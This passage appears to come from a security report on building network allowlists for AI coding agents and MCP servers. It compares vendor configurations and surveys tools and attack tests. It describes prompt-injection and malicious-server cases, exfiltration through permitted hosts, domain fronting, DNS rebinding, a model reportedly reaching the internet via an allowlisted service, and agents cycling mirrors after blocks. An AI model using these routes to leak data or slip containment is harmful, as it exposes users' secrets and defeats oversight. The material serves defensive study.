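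These rules explain the last row of the compiled example. Under GitHub's matching, archive.ubuntu.com covers azure.archive.ubuntu.com, and `*.pythonhosted.org` covers files.pythonhosted.org, so the compiler can drop the two covered entries. If it copied the entries unchanged into a Codex profile, it could drop only files.pythonhosted.org, leaving 39 entries.

Matching also affects how a compiler subtracts blocked domains from allowed ones. GitHub subtracts each blocked domain and all its subdomains. Suppose a project permits github.com and blocks gist.github.com, where users publish snippets of text. A compiler that only deleted matching strings would leave gist.github.com reachable, because that string isn't in the allowed list. The compiler has to emit a separate deny rule, and the enforcement point has to give that rule priority.

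Intersections have the same problem, as agentguard's code shows. When the library checks a request, it treats an allowed URL as covering every path beneath it, but when it intersects two manifests, it keeps only identical strings. If the parent permits `https://api.github.com` and the sub-agent requests the narrower `https://api.github.com/repos/acme/app`, the result is empty. This error grants no extra access, but it denies the sub-agent access it needs and should have.

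Checking only whether a URL begins with a permitted string can also be unsafe, because `https://api.example.com.attacker.net` begins with `https://api.example.com`. A comment in agentguard's code describes this risk, and the library instead parses the URL and compares the scheme, host and port exactly.

If the derivation leaves no permitted hosts, the compiler should explicitly switch the network off, because omitting the empty list could grant access. In GitHub's format, `network: {}` blocks everything, but omitting the field applies `defaults`. OpenAI's documents conflict on what happens when a Codex profile enables the network without any domain rules. *Permissions* describes full network access, while *codex-network-proxy* describes a proxy that blocks every request until someone configures an allowlist.

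### How project and administrator rules combine

An administrator can set network rules for everyone who uses Codex in an organisation. OpenAI's *Managed configuration* provides `allowed_domains`, `denied_domains` and a switch called `managed_allowed_domains_only`. The proxy's README, *codex-network-proxy*, sets out how these combine with a user's own rules. Write A for allowed domains and D for denied ones, with a subscript m for the administrator's managed rules and u for the user's:

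- By default, the list is (Aₘ ∪ Aᵤ) − (Dₘ ∪ Dᵤ).
- With the switch on, it is Aₘ − (Dₘ ∪ Dᵤ).

By default, a connection to an unlisted host can prompt the user for approval. With the switch on, the proxy refuses the connection without prompting the user. A denied host stays blocked in both modes, whoever denied it.

GitLab has nearly the same pair of rules. In flexible mode it merges a project's allowed domains with the administrator's, and in strict mode it ignores the project's allowed domains. Projects can add denied domains in both modes. In flexible mode, a project can also turn on the recommended bundle even if the administrator left it off, which adds 171 entries with one line. In strict mode, a project can only turn the bundle off.

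None of these four settings computes the intersection in the algorithm. Suppose the administrator permits api.github.com, pypi.org and registry.npmjs.org, while the dependency agent declares the three hosts it needs. Leaving aside deny rules and GitLab's baseline, the possible results are:

| Rule | Permitted hosts | Excess | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Union (Codex default, GitLab flexible) | 4 | registry.npmjs.org | none |
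| Administrator's list alone (Codex with the switch on, GitLab strict) | 3 | registry.npmjs.org | slack.com |
| Intersection | 2 | none | slack.com |

Under the union, every project gets the administrator's list and can add any other host. If the administrator's list applies alone, no project can exceed it, but every project gets all of it, and only the declaration's denials still have an effect. An administrator who serves many teams needs a long list (GitLab's can hold 500 domains), so each agent receives hosts that only other teams use. The intersection avoids this by allowing a project only the hosts that are both declared and on the administrator's list. An organisation that wants the intersection has to compute it before the settings reach either product, for example with a check that rejects any declaration naming a host outside the administrator's list. The administrator then decides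 whether to allow the missing chat host, and can add slack.com to the list without giving it to projects that never declared it.

Codex can also receive managed rules from OpenAI's cloud service, a company's device management on macOS, and a file on the machine. It doesn't merge lists from these sources. For each field, Codex uses the value from the highest-ranking source that sets it, even if that value is an empty list. A cloud rule with two domains therefore replaces a local list of twenty. If a user belongs to two groups with their own rules, Codex applies only the first matching group's rules and doesn't use the second group's to fill in fields the first leaves unset.

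Codex can also run without the cloud rules if the signed copy it keeps on the user's machine has expired and the download fails. An administrator who relies on the cloud rules to set maximum permissions would do well to put the same limits in the local file or in a firewall outside the machine.

### Resolving hostnames when the agent starts

AgentBox writes rules for a firewall that filters by IP address. When a container starts, a script first installs the MCP server's package from the npm or PyPI registry while the network is still open. It then looks up the IP addresses of the permitted hostnames, adds an outbound rule for each address with iptables, the Linux firewall tool, and blocks all other traffic. Bühler and colleagues considered Kubernetes plugins that filter by name or by HTTP request, but judged their overhead too high for a sandbox on one machine. They measured an average delay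 of 0.6 milliseconds from their own system.

Installing the package first keeps the registry off the list that applies while the server runs. Codex's cloud tasks follow the same order, running setup scripts with full internet access before the agent takes over. However, installing a package can execute code from it, so a malicious server could contact any host during installation. Since Docker mounts folders when it creates the container, that code could also read any files the user had already made available to the server.

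The addresses are correct only at the moment of the lookup. If a service moves to a new address while the container is running, the firewall blocks a host that the declaration permits, and the failure lasts until someone restarts the container or repeats the lookup. The firewall also continues to allow the old address, which a cloud provider may assign to another customer. Large services often return different addresses to different lookups, so a connection can fail even when nothing has moved.

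Shared addresses make the rules too permissive from the start. The CDN Fastly serves pypi.org along with many unrelated sites, so a rule that permits one of Fastly's addresses also permits the other sites there. AgentBox's rules work well against the malicious maps server described earlier, because its hidden code contacts a bare IP address used only by the attacker's machine. They would work less well against an attacker who put the receiving site behind the same CDN as a permitted host.

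A compiler that emits IP rules cannot translate wildcards directly, because an entry such as `*.pythonhosted.org` has no address to look up. The compiler has to replace the entry with named hosts, such as `files.pythonhosted.org`, which is possible only if someone knows which hosts the agent uses.

A proxy that checks hostnames avoids these problems but is vulnerable to DNS rebinding. Whoever controls a permitted host's DNS records can point its name at a new address after the proxy has checked it, such as the address of a machine inside the company's network. Codex's proxy refuses permitted names that resolve to private addresses, but *codex-network-proxy* states that the proxy cannot fully prevent rebinding without pinning the connection to the resolved address. The README recommends adding a lower-layer control, such as a firewall, for anyone who expects hostile DNS records. AgentBox does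 pin addresses, but this leaves it with the problems of stale and shared addresses.

### Manufacturer Usage Description

Network engineers have standardised a similar derivation for household and industrial devices. *Manufacturer Usage Description Specification* (Lear, Droms and Romascanu, 2019) defines a file in which a device's maker lists the connections the device needs. Its example is a light bulb that an owner controls from a phone. The bulb has to reach one online service and has no reason to contact a printer or a news site, so the network can block everything except that service without affecting the light.

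When the bulb joins a network, it sends the web address of its description. The nearest switch forwards the address to a program called the MUD manager, which downloads the description from the maker's server and checks its signature. The manager may also look up the listed hosts in a reputation service and ask the administrator for permission. It then translates the description into access rules and installs them on the switch. When the bulb disconnects, the network removes the rules.

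Most steps of the agent derivation have a counterpart here. Validation includes checking the signature, and the manager permits a baseline of name lookup and clock synchronisation by default. Some entries are placeholders, like ecosystem identifiers. A maker can write `my-controller` for the equipment that manages the device, and the local administrator supplies the actual hosts. The vendor supplies the hosts for `python`, and they are the same for every user. Each device also gets its own rules, as each MCP server does in AgentBox, so a bulb doesn't gain the printer's access.

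The specification is stricter about IP addresses than AgentBox is. Makers are supposed to use names and placeholders, and managers are not supposed to apply a file automatically if it contains IP addresses. Managers also have to keep their mappings current, so that a name doesn't stay tied to an old address.

Lear and colleagues call a description's contents "not directives, but suggestions", and a manager may ignore any part of one. This is closer to the algorithm's ceiling than anything in Codex or GitLab, because the administrator can accept some of a device's declared destinations and refuse the rest.

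The specification excludes general-purpose computers, because a maker cannot predict whom their owners will want to contact, and devices that have a single use but communicate very broadly. By that standard the dependency agent qualifies, since it contacts the same three hosts on every run. A coding assistant that answers whatever its user asks is more like a general-purpose computer. The comparison also holds only if someone in the supply chain takes responsibility for the description, and 87% of the skills that Pandey and colleagues examined pre-approved no tools. If nobody has written down the destinations, someone has to find them by reading the code or running the agent.

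## Tools that find the destinations an agent needs

A tool that drafts a missing declaration can look for destinations in the agent's source code and documentation, a recording of its traffic, and the description of its task. The dependency agent's code probably contains api.github.com and pypi.org, but it may not contain slack.com if the agent posts through Slack's Python library, because the address is inside the library. A recording would include slack.com if the agent posted a note while the recording ran. Code shows which hosts the agent can contact, and a recording shows which ones it did contact, but neither shows whether the job required them. The task description names no hosts, but the tool can use it to leave out hosts the job doesn't require.

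### Drafting a manifest from source code

AgentBound includes a tool called AgentManifestGen that writes manifests for MCP servers. Bühler and colleagues describe the following process:

1. A model, gpt-5-mini in their evaluation, reads the server's code and documentation. It drafts a short description and a list of the capabilities the server needs, with a reason for each.
2. Software rejects any draft that uses a capability outside the fixed vocabulary or omits a reason.
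3. The model repeats the work until there are five drafts, because its answers vary from run to run.
4. A stronger model, gpt-5, compares the five drafts with the code and merges them into one manifest.

The closed vocabulary stops the model from inventing permissions that AgentBox could not enforce, and a maintainer can check the reasons. The merge mostly removes entries. For the manifests that maintainers later accepted, the drafts often included capabilities, such as screen capture, that the final version lacked. Bühler and colleagues ran the tool on 296 popular servers, once with their own vocabulary and once with Android's, for $99.25 in total, or about 17 cents per manifest.

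General outgoing network access appeared in 83.1% of the 296 manifests in AgentBound's vocabulary, so someone still has to find the hosts for about five servers in six. AgentManifestGen can propose some of them, because its drafting prompt also requests fixed values, such as the address of the only API a server calls. But the tool ignores dependency files to keep large repositories manageable, so it could miss an address that appears only inside a library. Li and colleagues' source-code scanner also skips third-party code, and it counts calls to network functions without working out which addresses they contact.

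### What the AgentManifestGen evaluation measured

Bühler and colleagues sent 96 of the manifests to the servers' maintainers as GitHub issues, asking whether the capabilities were correct and whether any were missing.

| Outcome | Manifests | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No reply | 71 | 74% |
| Accepted | 17 | 17.7% |
| Rejected | 4 | 4.2% |
| Still under discussion | 4 | 4.2% |

The reported accuracy of 80.9% is 17 acceptances out of 21 decided replies. If the four manifests under discussion counted as failures, the figure would be 68%. With 21 replies, a 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 60% to 92%, and that range assumes the silent maintainers would have answered like those who replied.

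Bühler and colleagues left specific values, such as URLs, out of the issues, so the maintainers judged only general capabilities. The maintainer of a weather server could confirm that it needs `mcp.ac.network.client` without considering specific hosts. The 80.9% therefore doesn't measure the accuracy of a host list. One maintainer asked for more detail, objecting that the server should be able to read only the environment variables it uses. The same objection applies to a server that can contact any host.

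As a second check, two of the paper's authors wrote manifests by hand for 48 of the 96 servers. They decided whether each server needed each of 17 capabilities, one fewer than the full vocabulary, for a total of 816 decisions. AgentManifestGen matched 787 of them, or 96.5%. Most of these decisions are easy because a typical server needs few capabilities. The four most common capabilities add up to about 2.9 per server across the 296 manifests, so a blank manifest would match roughly four fifths of the decisions.

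In 23 of the 29 mismatches, the tool left out a capability that the human author had included, and in the other six it added one. These counts are hard to reconcile with the precision of 0.94 and recall of 0.96 that Bühler and colleagues also report, since more omissions than additions should make recall the lower of the two. Despite these omissions, no maintainer reported a missing capability, so the paper gives a recall of 100% for the maintainers' review. The maintainers who replied may have received better manifests than the rest. It is also easier to question a listed entry than to notice a missing one, and omissions would be even harder to spot in a host list with dozens of entries.

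### Tracing addresses and commands

*From Source Code to Network Profile* (Lotto, Almenhali et al., 2026) describes AutoMUD, which generates Manufacturer Usage Description files from a device's source code. A language model helps interpret what each piece of network code is for, but AutoMUD adds a port number to the file only if a parser can resolve it from the code. For example, the remote-login program OpenSSH defines a constant called `SSH_CHANNEL_PORT_LISTENER` with the value 2, which a careless tool might mistake for a port number. AutoMUD checks where the constant is used, finds that it only labels a type of channel, and leaves it out. If a value depends on the user's configuration, AutoMUD puts it on a review list instead of granting access.

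Lotto and colleagues tested AutoMUD on a repository that contained OpenSSH and the download programs curl and wget. It recovered all 23 groups of endpoints in a reference profile they had written by hand. Each run took almost ten hours and 60 million tokens on average. The reference may not be fully independent of the tool. Lotto and colleagues say they built it separately, but also that AutoMUD led them to proxy features of OpenSSH they had at first overlooked, and the reference includes those features' ports.

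The test covered protocols and ports. It could hardly have covered hostnames, because curl and wget connect to whatever address the user types, and their source code doesn't contain that address. The same problem arises when an agent runs curl from a shell, because the model writes the address into the command while it works.

SkillGuard deals with this by examining each command just before it runs. A skill's shell permission is a poor guide to what a command will do, since one command can read files, install packages and contact outside services. Once the shell permission check passes, SkillGuard starts a small read-only helper agent. The helper reads the command and any scripts it refers to in the workspace, then lists the capabilities they require. SkillGuard compares that list with the skill's manifest and blocks the command if a capability is denied or the analysis fails. In the Word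 document attack described earlier, the helper found that the "backup" script needed `POST_WEB`.

A skill's author could run a similar helper before publishing and use its output as a draft manifest. Pan and colleagues' helper reports capabilities, so it would return `POST_WEB` even if the script contained the destination's full URL. Extending it to report literal URLs looks straightforward, but a person or a test run would still have to supply any URLs that the script assembles from settings or earlier results.

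### Generating a list from recorded traffic

Hamza, Ranathunga and colleagues (2019), in *Verifying and Monitoring IoTs Network Behavior using MUD Profiles*, built MUDgee, a tool that generates usage descriptions from packet captures. They recorded traffic from 28 household devices over six months. MUDgee stores each hostname a device looks up with the address returned, and later writes the hostname into the rule in place of the address. A blood pressure monitor looked up one host and uploaded its readings there through one port, so its profile permits one internet destination. Of the 28 devices, 22 had similarly fixed behavior.

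The other profiles were looser. Some devices contacted servers without looking up their names first. If MUDgee sees more than five such addresses on the same port, it permits every address on that port, so a recording of traffic to six servers can produce a rule that covers the whole internet.

An Amazon Echo, a speaker that users can extend with add-on skills, contacted an Australian news site when someone asked for it, and a light bulb maker's website because the test home had that company's bulbs. Hamza and colleagues conclude that a manufacturer cannot define the destinations of such a device in advance. The same is true of a general-purpose agent, and a recording of its traffic mostly reflects what its users happened to ask for at the time.

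Cloud administrators use the same approach to narrow account permissions. According to AWS's *IAM Access Analyzer policy generation*, the analyzer reads up to 90 days of activity logs for a user or role and drafts a policy that permits the actions it finds. The draft has placeholders for specific resources, which a person has to fill in. It also omits actions the logs don't track, such as passing a role to another service, even if the account uses them often.

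#### How unwanted traffic gets in

AWS notes that the analyzer also reviews actions that the existing policy denied. A denied action may be one the account needs, or it may be an intruder's attempt that the policy correctly blocked. Anyone who builds an allowlist from a firewall's log of blocked connections faces the same ambiguity. GitHub provides a command that lists the domains its firewall blocked during a run, and it advises developers with network errors to check that the required domains are on the allowlist. If a prompt injection caused the blocked connection, adding the domain would give the attacker the access that the firewall had blocked.

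Unwanted entries can also come from ordinary background traffic. The Echo's recorded destinations include www.example.com, a domain reserved for documentation. The trace shows that the speaker contacted the site but not why. Lotto and colleagues argue that traces generally contain little evidence about which component or setting opened a connection. A reviewer can't easily tell a required service from a library's usage reporting, and is likely to keep both.

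#### How rare needs get left out

A recording can contain nearly every destination and still be unlikely to contain all of them. Suppose an agent has n destinations, r of which are rare. Let x be the number of times it can be expected to contact each common destination during the recording, and αx the number for each rare one, with α below 1. If the contacts occur independently and at a steady rate, the probability that the recording includes every destination is

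P = (1 − e⁻ˣ)ⁿ⁻ʳ × (1 − e⁻ᵅˣ)ʳ

Lotto and colleagues apply this formula to their 23 endpoint groups, with a recording long enough to give each common group a 95% chance of appearing:

| Rare groups | Chance of a complete recording | Average share of groups recorded |
|---|---|---|
| none | 31% | 95% |
| one, ten times rarer | 8.4% | 92% |
| one, 100 times rarer | 0.95% | 91% |

The paper prints the last two probabilities as 0.838 and 0.0955, ten times what its formula gives. The corrected values strengthen its argument, because a single rare destination almost guarantees an incomplete list while the recording still looks about 90% complete. The assumption of a steady rate also makes recording look more effective than it is, because some destinations, such as a backup server, are needed only when something fails, and recording normal operation will not reveal them.

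### Checking each action against the task

*SkillScope* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) starts from what the user asked for. One example is deep-work, a skill that tracks and charts a user's work sessions. If the user asks for the last seven days, the skill only needs to read local records, but its instructions also tell the agent to send the report to an outside recipient on the messaging service Telegram. That would be legitimate if the user had asked to share the report, so you can't tell from the code or a recording whether the skill should contact Telegram.

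SkillScope first maps the actions in the skill's instructions and scripts, their order, and the data they pass on. A model flags any action that might go beyond the skill's stated purpose. For each path that leads to a flagged action, SkillScope writes a user request that should trigger it and creates any small test files the request needs. It then runs the skill with and without the flagged action. A model judges whether the request authorized the action and whether the run without it still accomplished what the user wanted. The action is over-privileged for that request if it was unauthorized or unnecessary.

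In a test on 200 hand-labeled skills, SkillScope found 95 of the 100 over-privileged skills and wrongly flagged six of the other 100. It found only 76 when Wu and colleagues generated the test requests from each skill's description alone, without the map of its actions. A short description evidently leaves out much of what a skill can do. In a larger scan, SkillScope flagged 6,590 of 68,312 public skills, almost one in ten, and a manual audit of 300 flagged skills supported about 94% of the verdicts.

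SkillScope finds unnecessary actions and does not produce a host list, but its method could help prune one by blocking a single host, repeating the task and checking the result. This would work for the dependency agent, which would fail if any one of its three hosts were blocked. It would work less well for an agent with two mirrors of the same package registry. The task would succeed with either mirror blocked, so the test would mark both as unnecessary, and removing both would break the agent. The test also could not show whether a host is needed if none of the test requests reach it.

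### Suggestions while the author is writing

GitHub's workflow compiler warns developers to replace pypi.org with the identifier `python`, and it doesn't examine code, traffic or tasks before doing so. GitHub's reason is that identifiers are easier to maintain.

Accepting the suggestion adds every host in the identifier's group that isn't already on the list. Any added hosts that the work needs reduce the shortfall, and the rest are excess. The suggestion helps an agent that installs packages with pip, because it also needs files.pythonhosted.org. The dependency agent needs none of the added hosts, so it gets 12 unnecessary entries if the group matches Copilot's.

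The compiler bases its warning on the hostname, so both agents' developers get the same message. It doesn't warn when a list is broader than the agent needs, so a developer who writes `python` for an agent that needs only pypi.org sees no message. Developers who clear every warning will therefore tend to have wider lists. A more precise tool could check the project for a `pip install` command and, if it found one, suggest adding only files.pythonhosted.org.

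### A procedure for drafting the list

Since each kind of evidence misses something, an author would do best to combine them and have a maintainer make the final decision:

1. Search the code, the configuration and the installed libraries for hosts, and note the file in which each one appears. Put any host that depends on a setting or a user's request on a separate list of open questions.
2. Record the agent doing representative tasks in a test environment that contains no private data. For each host, note which program contacted it and during which task. (A later section covers how many runs to record.)
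3. Ask the maintainer which services the agent uses before showing them the draft. This guards against the omissions that reviewers of a finished list tend to overlook.
4. Have the maintainer prune the draft by asking which step of the work would fail without each host. If the answer is unclear, block the host and repeat the task.
5. Record the evidence and the reason for every decision, including the removals, so that nobody adds a rejected host back by mistake.

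Lotto and colleagues tested how useful such records are by inserting five errors into AutoMUD's profiles, one at a time. The altered profiles were all still valid files, so a format check would have accepted them. A language model that received each profile with its supporting records found all five errors and recommended no changes to correct rules. The test was fairly easy because the records still contained the evidence that contradicted each error. Without the records, though, the model would have had only a list of plausible rules.

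For the dependency agent, the finished record might look like this, with an invented telemetry host as an example of background traffic:

| Host | Evidence | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| api.github.com | repository tool's code, every recorded run | keep | reads the repository and opens the pull request |
| pypi.org | configuration file, every recorded run | keep | looks up new releases |
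| slack.com | chat library's code, runs that found an update | keep | posts the note to the team |
| files.pythonhosted.org | compiler's suggestion of `python` | remove | the agent never downloads packages |
| telemetry.example.com | recorded traffic only | remove | a library reports usage statistics, and the task succeeds without it |

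## What a list that is too wide lets through

The dependency agent would have worked just as well if its maintainer had kept files.pythonhosted.org and the telemetry host on the list. The harm an unneeded host can cause depends on what an outsider can do with it, so the number of extra entries is a poor measure of risk.

### How excess gets onto a list

A broad wildcard can permit hosts that the agent doesn't need. For example, an entry of `*.pypi.org`, written to permit package lookups, also permits upload.pypi.org, where developers publish packages. In GitHub's format, a plain `pypi.org` entry has the same effect. Docker's *Policies* gives a sample command for installing dependencies that permits `*.npmjs.org`, `*.pypi.org`, files.pythonhosted.org and github.com, so an agent that only needs to download packages can also contact a site where anyone can post. Leaving out the port can also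 widen an entry. According to Anthropic, an entry without a port in Claude Code permits every port on the host, whereas *Tracekit Box* (Ghosh, 2026) describes a sandbox in which a bare hostname covers only the two standard web ports.

Bundles add hosts that a project may never contact. *Permission Denied* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents in locked-down environments, adapted the default list for Claude Code on the web into a high-security policy that permits the same 205 domains for every task. The dependency agent would leave at least 200 of them unused. By default, Superconductor, a platform that runs coding agents, turns on a bundle that includes `*.k8s.io` and `ppa.launchpad.net`, where outside developers can publish Ubuntu packages.

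An entry that the agent needs can also allow requests it doesn't need, such as those to other repositories on api.github.com. Anyone can open an account there, including an attacker. GitLab's fixed baseline has the same problem because it includes gitlab.com and all its subdomains. *MCP-38* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) recounts a case from early 2025 in which attackers put malicious files in public GitHub repositories. A developer's assistant read one of the files and then used a second tool to extract data from private repositories. An entry for GitHub permits the agent to read both the malicious file and the private code, and the agent could send what it steals to a public repository on the same host.

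The list also grows with each tool. Superconductor, for example, automatically adds an MCP server's network rules when a user enables the server. What an agent can do at a permitted host can grow even if the list stays the same. GitHub's official MCP server offers more than 90 tools, and most agent software has no easy way to restrict an agent to a safe subset, according to *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025). Almost all of that software also picks up new tools while running. If an update adds a tool that deletes repositories, the agent can use it through the allowlist entry that someone approved for reading issues.

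Even a list that is exact for an agent can be too wide for a particular run. On a day with no new releases, the dependency agent has no reason to post to slack.com, but the list still permits it.

### AgentBound's attack tests

Bühler and colleagues tested AgentBound against three sets of malicious MCP servers. They wrote the first server themselves to steal SSH private keys, which let a developer log in to other machines. Without the sandbox, it stole the key. With all network access blocked, it read the key but could not send it. In the full sandbox, it could not read the key.

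The second set contained four servers from a public dataset, each a malicious version of a harmless original. AgentManifestGen supplied the manifests.

| Attack | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A server changes the host it calls while running (two servers) | blocked | the new host was not on the list |
| One server's tool description changes how the agent uses another server's payment tool | succeeded | only a parameter changed, and the endpoint was a permitted one |
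| SQL injection, in which crafted input becomes a database command | succeeded | the server needs the database for its normal work |

The third set was a public security challenge with ten servers. AgentBox stopped six of them, including one that changed its tool description after gaining the user's trust. It did not stop two prompt injections that affected only the model, or a flaw in one server's logic that involved no files or connections. The tenth server combined several attacks, and AgentBox stopped some of them. If that server counts as stopped, the total for the two public sets is nine out of 14, which matches the paper's count.

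The network list clearly stopped only the two host-changing servers. Limits on file and shell access stopped at least two of the challenge servers, and the key-stealing test blocked all network access, so it did not test a list. The conditions also favored the defense. Bühler and colleagues wrote or checked the manifests, and the host-changing servers switched to bare IP addresses that no legitimate entry covered. The tests did not include wider lists, so they cannot show how much protection an operator loses with each extra host.

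### A right to send email

About a fifth of the attacks tried got past SkillGuard, and they show the same limit. Pan and colleagues sort them into two kinds, one of which reused permissions that the manifest already declared, as in the mass forward of a user's inbox described earlier. To distinguish that from a message the user requested, a control has to compare the recipients, and perhaps the number of messages, with the request.

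Other attacks changed only content. In one, the agent received an injected instruction to replace politically sensitive words in a document. It needed the same read and write permissions as for any other edit and did not have to contact an attacker.

### Data leaving through a permitted host

Data can leak through a permitted host if the agent can send it there and an outsider can read it afterwards. By this test, most of the 34 infrastructure hosts in GitHub's `defaults` group add little risk. An attacker has no account on a certificate authority's server where they could collect the agent's requests. Allowing api.github.com, which the dependency agent needs, is probably more dangerous than allowing all 23 certificate hosts. The package mirrors in the group deserve a closer look, mainly because of what the agent might download from them.

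Ghosh describes his system as deciding "who the agent may talk to, not what it says". *Names Are Not Objects* (2026) reports the same limit for ZTAC, a system that confines coding agents. Two attacks still succeeded against ZTAC, both by sending an encoded secret to a permitted endpoint.

### Permitted services that connect onward

A permitted service can also relay an agent's data to a host that is not on the allowlist. Ghosh's example is the Go module proxy, which fetches packages for programs written in Go and can relay data because it makes connections for its callers. The enforcement point records only the agent's connection to the proxy, which is a permitted host.

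In July 2026, OpenAI (2026) and Hugging Face disclosed that a model under evaluation had reached the internet through an allowlisted service. InfoQ's *GitLab Warns That AI Agent Sandboxes Are Only as Secure as Their Network Access* (2026) draws the general lesson that permitted registries, code hosts and internal services become part of the agent's attack surface. An operator who runs such a service can give it its own allowlist. For an outside service, the operator can only decide whether the agent needs it and which of its functions the agent may use.

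The dependency agent's list has no excess by hostname, but two of its three entries are open to both problems:

| Host | Could an outsider read what the agent sends? | Can the service connect onward? |
|---|---|---|
| api.github.com | yes, in a public repository or another account | yes, if a push starts an automated job |
| pypi.org | no, for ordinary lookups | no, for ordinary lookups |
| slack.com | yes, in a workspace the outsider belongs to | yes, to fetch previews of linked pages |

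### Method and path rules

Cloudflare's *Dynamic, identity-aware, and secure Sandbox auth* (2026) includes a few lines of code that reject every request except GET, much like the method setting for Codex's cloud tasks. A GET request can still carry data in its URL. Path rules like the earlier ones for acme/app fit the dependency agent better, because it has to write to GitHub.

Both kinds of rule require decryption, which creates its own problems. Programs in the sandbox have to trust the proxy's certificate authority. Cloudflare creates a separate authority for each sandbox and keeps the private key outside it. Some programs still fail. Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool* lists `gh`, `gcloud` and `terraform` as tools that may reject certificates in its sandbox on macOS. It suggests running them outside the sandbox or, with a decrypting proxy, weakening the network isolation.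 The proxy also handles passwords and source code in readable form, so the operator has to protect it as carefully as that data.

Decryption also helps against domain fronting, in which a request names a permitted host in the part the proxy can read and a different host in the encrypted part. If one CDN serves both hosts, it may deliver the request to the unlisted one. Ghosh's proxy refuses a connection unless the server name in the connection's unencrypted opening matches the host the agent requested. A proxy has to decrypt the request to check the name inside it too.

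Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* describes a proxy that Anthropic uses outside the sandbox to check git operations themselves. It can verify, for example, that the agent is pushing only to the configured branch. This comes close to permitting exactly what the job requires, but someone has to write and maintain such a proxy for each protocol.

### Private mirrors

An organization can run a private mirror, an internal copy of a public package registry, and allow agents to reach the mirror instead of the public registry. For an agent that installs Python packages, one internal host could replace the 13 in Copilot's Python group. An agent that can reach only the mirror cannot publish stolen data on the public registry, and outsiders cannot read packages or requests on the mirror.

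An organization that runs a package mirror has to store the packages, keep them current and patch the mirror's software. A mirror that fetches missing packages on demand connects to outside servers on the agent's behalf, so it needs its own strict egress rules. A mirror that copies an approved set of packages on a schedule doesn't make outside connections in response to the agent's requests, but developers have to wait whenever they need a package outside the set.

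If the agent needs a registry only during setup, the operator can remove the registry from the list afterwards instead of using a mirror. In Cloudflare's example, a sandbox can contact github.com and npmjs.org while it installs packages, and then loses all HTTP access without a restart. This is stricter than AgentBox, which leaves the whole network open during installation. Removing all HTTP access doesn't suit the dependency agent, which posts to GitHub and Slack at the end of its run.

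### Credentials held outside the sandbox

An agent that holds an access token can leak it through any permitted host that an outsider can read from, and the outsider can then use the token from anywhere. Short-lived identity tokens reduce the damage, but Cloudflare notes that many services do not support them. The alternative is to keep the token outside the sandbox and have the proxy add it to outgoing requests.

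In Claude Code's version, commands receive a placeholder, and the proxy substitutes the real token on requests to the hosts the user lists for that token. If the user lists none, the proxy does this for every host on the allowlist, so a wide allowlist also exposes the token to more hosts. Ghosh's proxy is stricter because it inserts a secret into only one header, only for exact hosts, and removes the secret from any response it can read.

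This protects the token, but the agent can still send source code to a permitted host. A proxy can reduce that risk too if it overwrites the credential on every request, as Cloudflare's sample code does for github.com. Suppose the proxy gives every request to api.github.com a token that works only for the team's repository. If an injected instruction gave the agent a token for an attacker's account, the proxy would replace it, and the agent could not write to that account. A proxy that only swaps placeholders would leave the attacker's token in place.

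Adding credentials this way requires decryption, which is still experimental in Claude Code's built-in proxy. Requests to Amazon's cloud services are harder to handle because each carries a signature computed from its contents. Claude Code's proxy can re-sign ordinary requests but not streaming uploads or presigned URLs, so those fail. On macOS, commands cannot read a masked credential file, so tools that need the file to log in stop working in the sandbox.

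Podala Narasimha gives the agent no network route to the control interface of the cluster it manages. Tool servers behind the gateway hold the credentials and carry out the changes. The dependency agent could use the same design, with a repository tool that can only read the project and open a pull request. Its allowlist would then contain the gateway instead of api.github.com, but the team would have to build and secure a tool for every operation the agent needs.

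### How much an exact list protects

An exact host list protects well against code that calls an unlisted host, as AgentBound's two host-changing servers did, and against injected instructions that name an attacker's own site. An attacker then has to work through a service that the agent already uses. That leaves very little to exploit on pypi.org, but for api.github.com and slack.com, most of the remaining protection has to come from path rules, fixed credentials or narrower tools.

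*Names Are Not Objects* gives two ways to deal with leaks through permitted endpoints. One is to track information from when the agent reads something sensitive to when it sends a request. The other is to ensure that no component has both sensitive data and a way to send it out. The dependency agent could partly do this by splitting its work between two components. One would read pypi.org and return only version numbers, which ordinary software would check for the right format. The other would hold the repository and open the pull request, without ever reading a package description. It could still send data out, but instructions written by strangers on pypi.org would no longer reach it. The team would lose any summary of the release notes, since strangers write those too.

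Human approval is another option. Podala Narasimha's sandboxes usually have no external access, and tasks that need it go through an inspecting proxy and an approval step. Approval works best when requests are rare, because an agent's explanation can persuade reviewers and frequent prompts can tire them, as *Names Are Not Objects* warns.

Some harms require no suspicious connection. Fixing the SQL injection flaw took better checks on the server's input, and spotting the altered document took a reader who knew what it should say. An agent can also edit a build file that later runs on a developer's machine, outside the sandbox and its allowlist. Only someone who reviews the edit before the next build can catch it.

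## What a list that is too narrow breaks, and how to choose the width

Removing a host from the allowlist closes a route for an attacker, but it may also block something the agent needs. The dependency agent's team would soon notice if the chat host were missing. Other missing hosts cause problems that look like a slow run, a weak answer or a bug in the agent, and the operator may never trace them to the allowlist.

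### How a missing host shows itself

A failed installation is the easiest symptom to recognize, and *Permission Denied* recorded what agents do after one. The benchmark ran 12 coding agents, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, on 89 command-line tasks, both with open access and with access limited to a fixed list of 205 domains. When the list was in force, a request to any other domain returned a "403" error that didn't mention a policy. One task needs a package for the statistics language R. In 31 of 36 trials, R's main download sites returned this error, and the agents tried one mirror after another until they found the package in a permitted operating-system repository.

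Trials that hit the network block had 10.5 refused requests on average, and one trial had 171. About 62% of the refused requests went to a destination that the proxy had already blocked in the same trial. Package installers retry automatically, so the models did not choose all of these repeats.

Workarounds also cost money, and an operator who tracks only the success rate can miss the increase. When Codex had to build a C compiler under the strict policy, its success rate stayed at about 84%, but the median cost of a run almost tripled, mostly because Codex assembled the missing tools by other means.

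The host list caused only part of the damage, because the same policy also made most of the file system read-only and removed administrator rights. On the 82 tasks that remained solvable, average success fell from 72.5% to 65.1% under the full policy. Removing administrator rights alone lowered it to 66.9%, so the host list and the other limits together account for the remaining 1.8 points.

A list of 205 domains contained only nine of the 30 outside domains that the official solutions to the 89 tasks use. Yet the network policy by itself made only one task impossible, because a permitted host offered an equivalent file in every other case. Whether a task needs a particular host therefore depends on whether permitted hosts offer substitutes, and on how much time the agent may spend looking for them.

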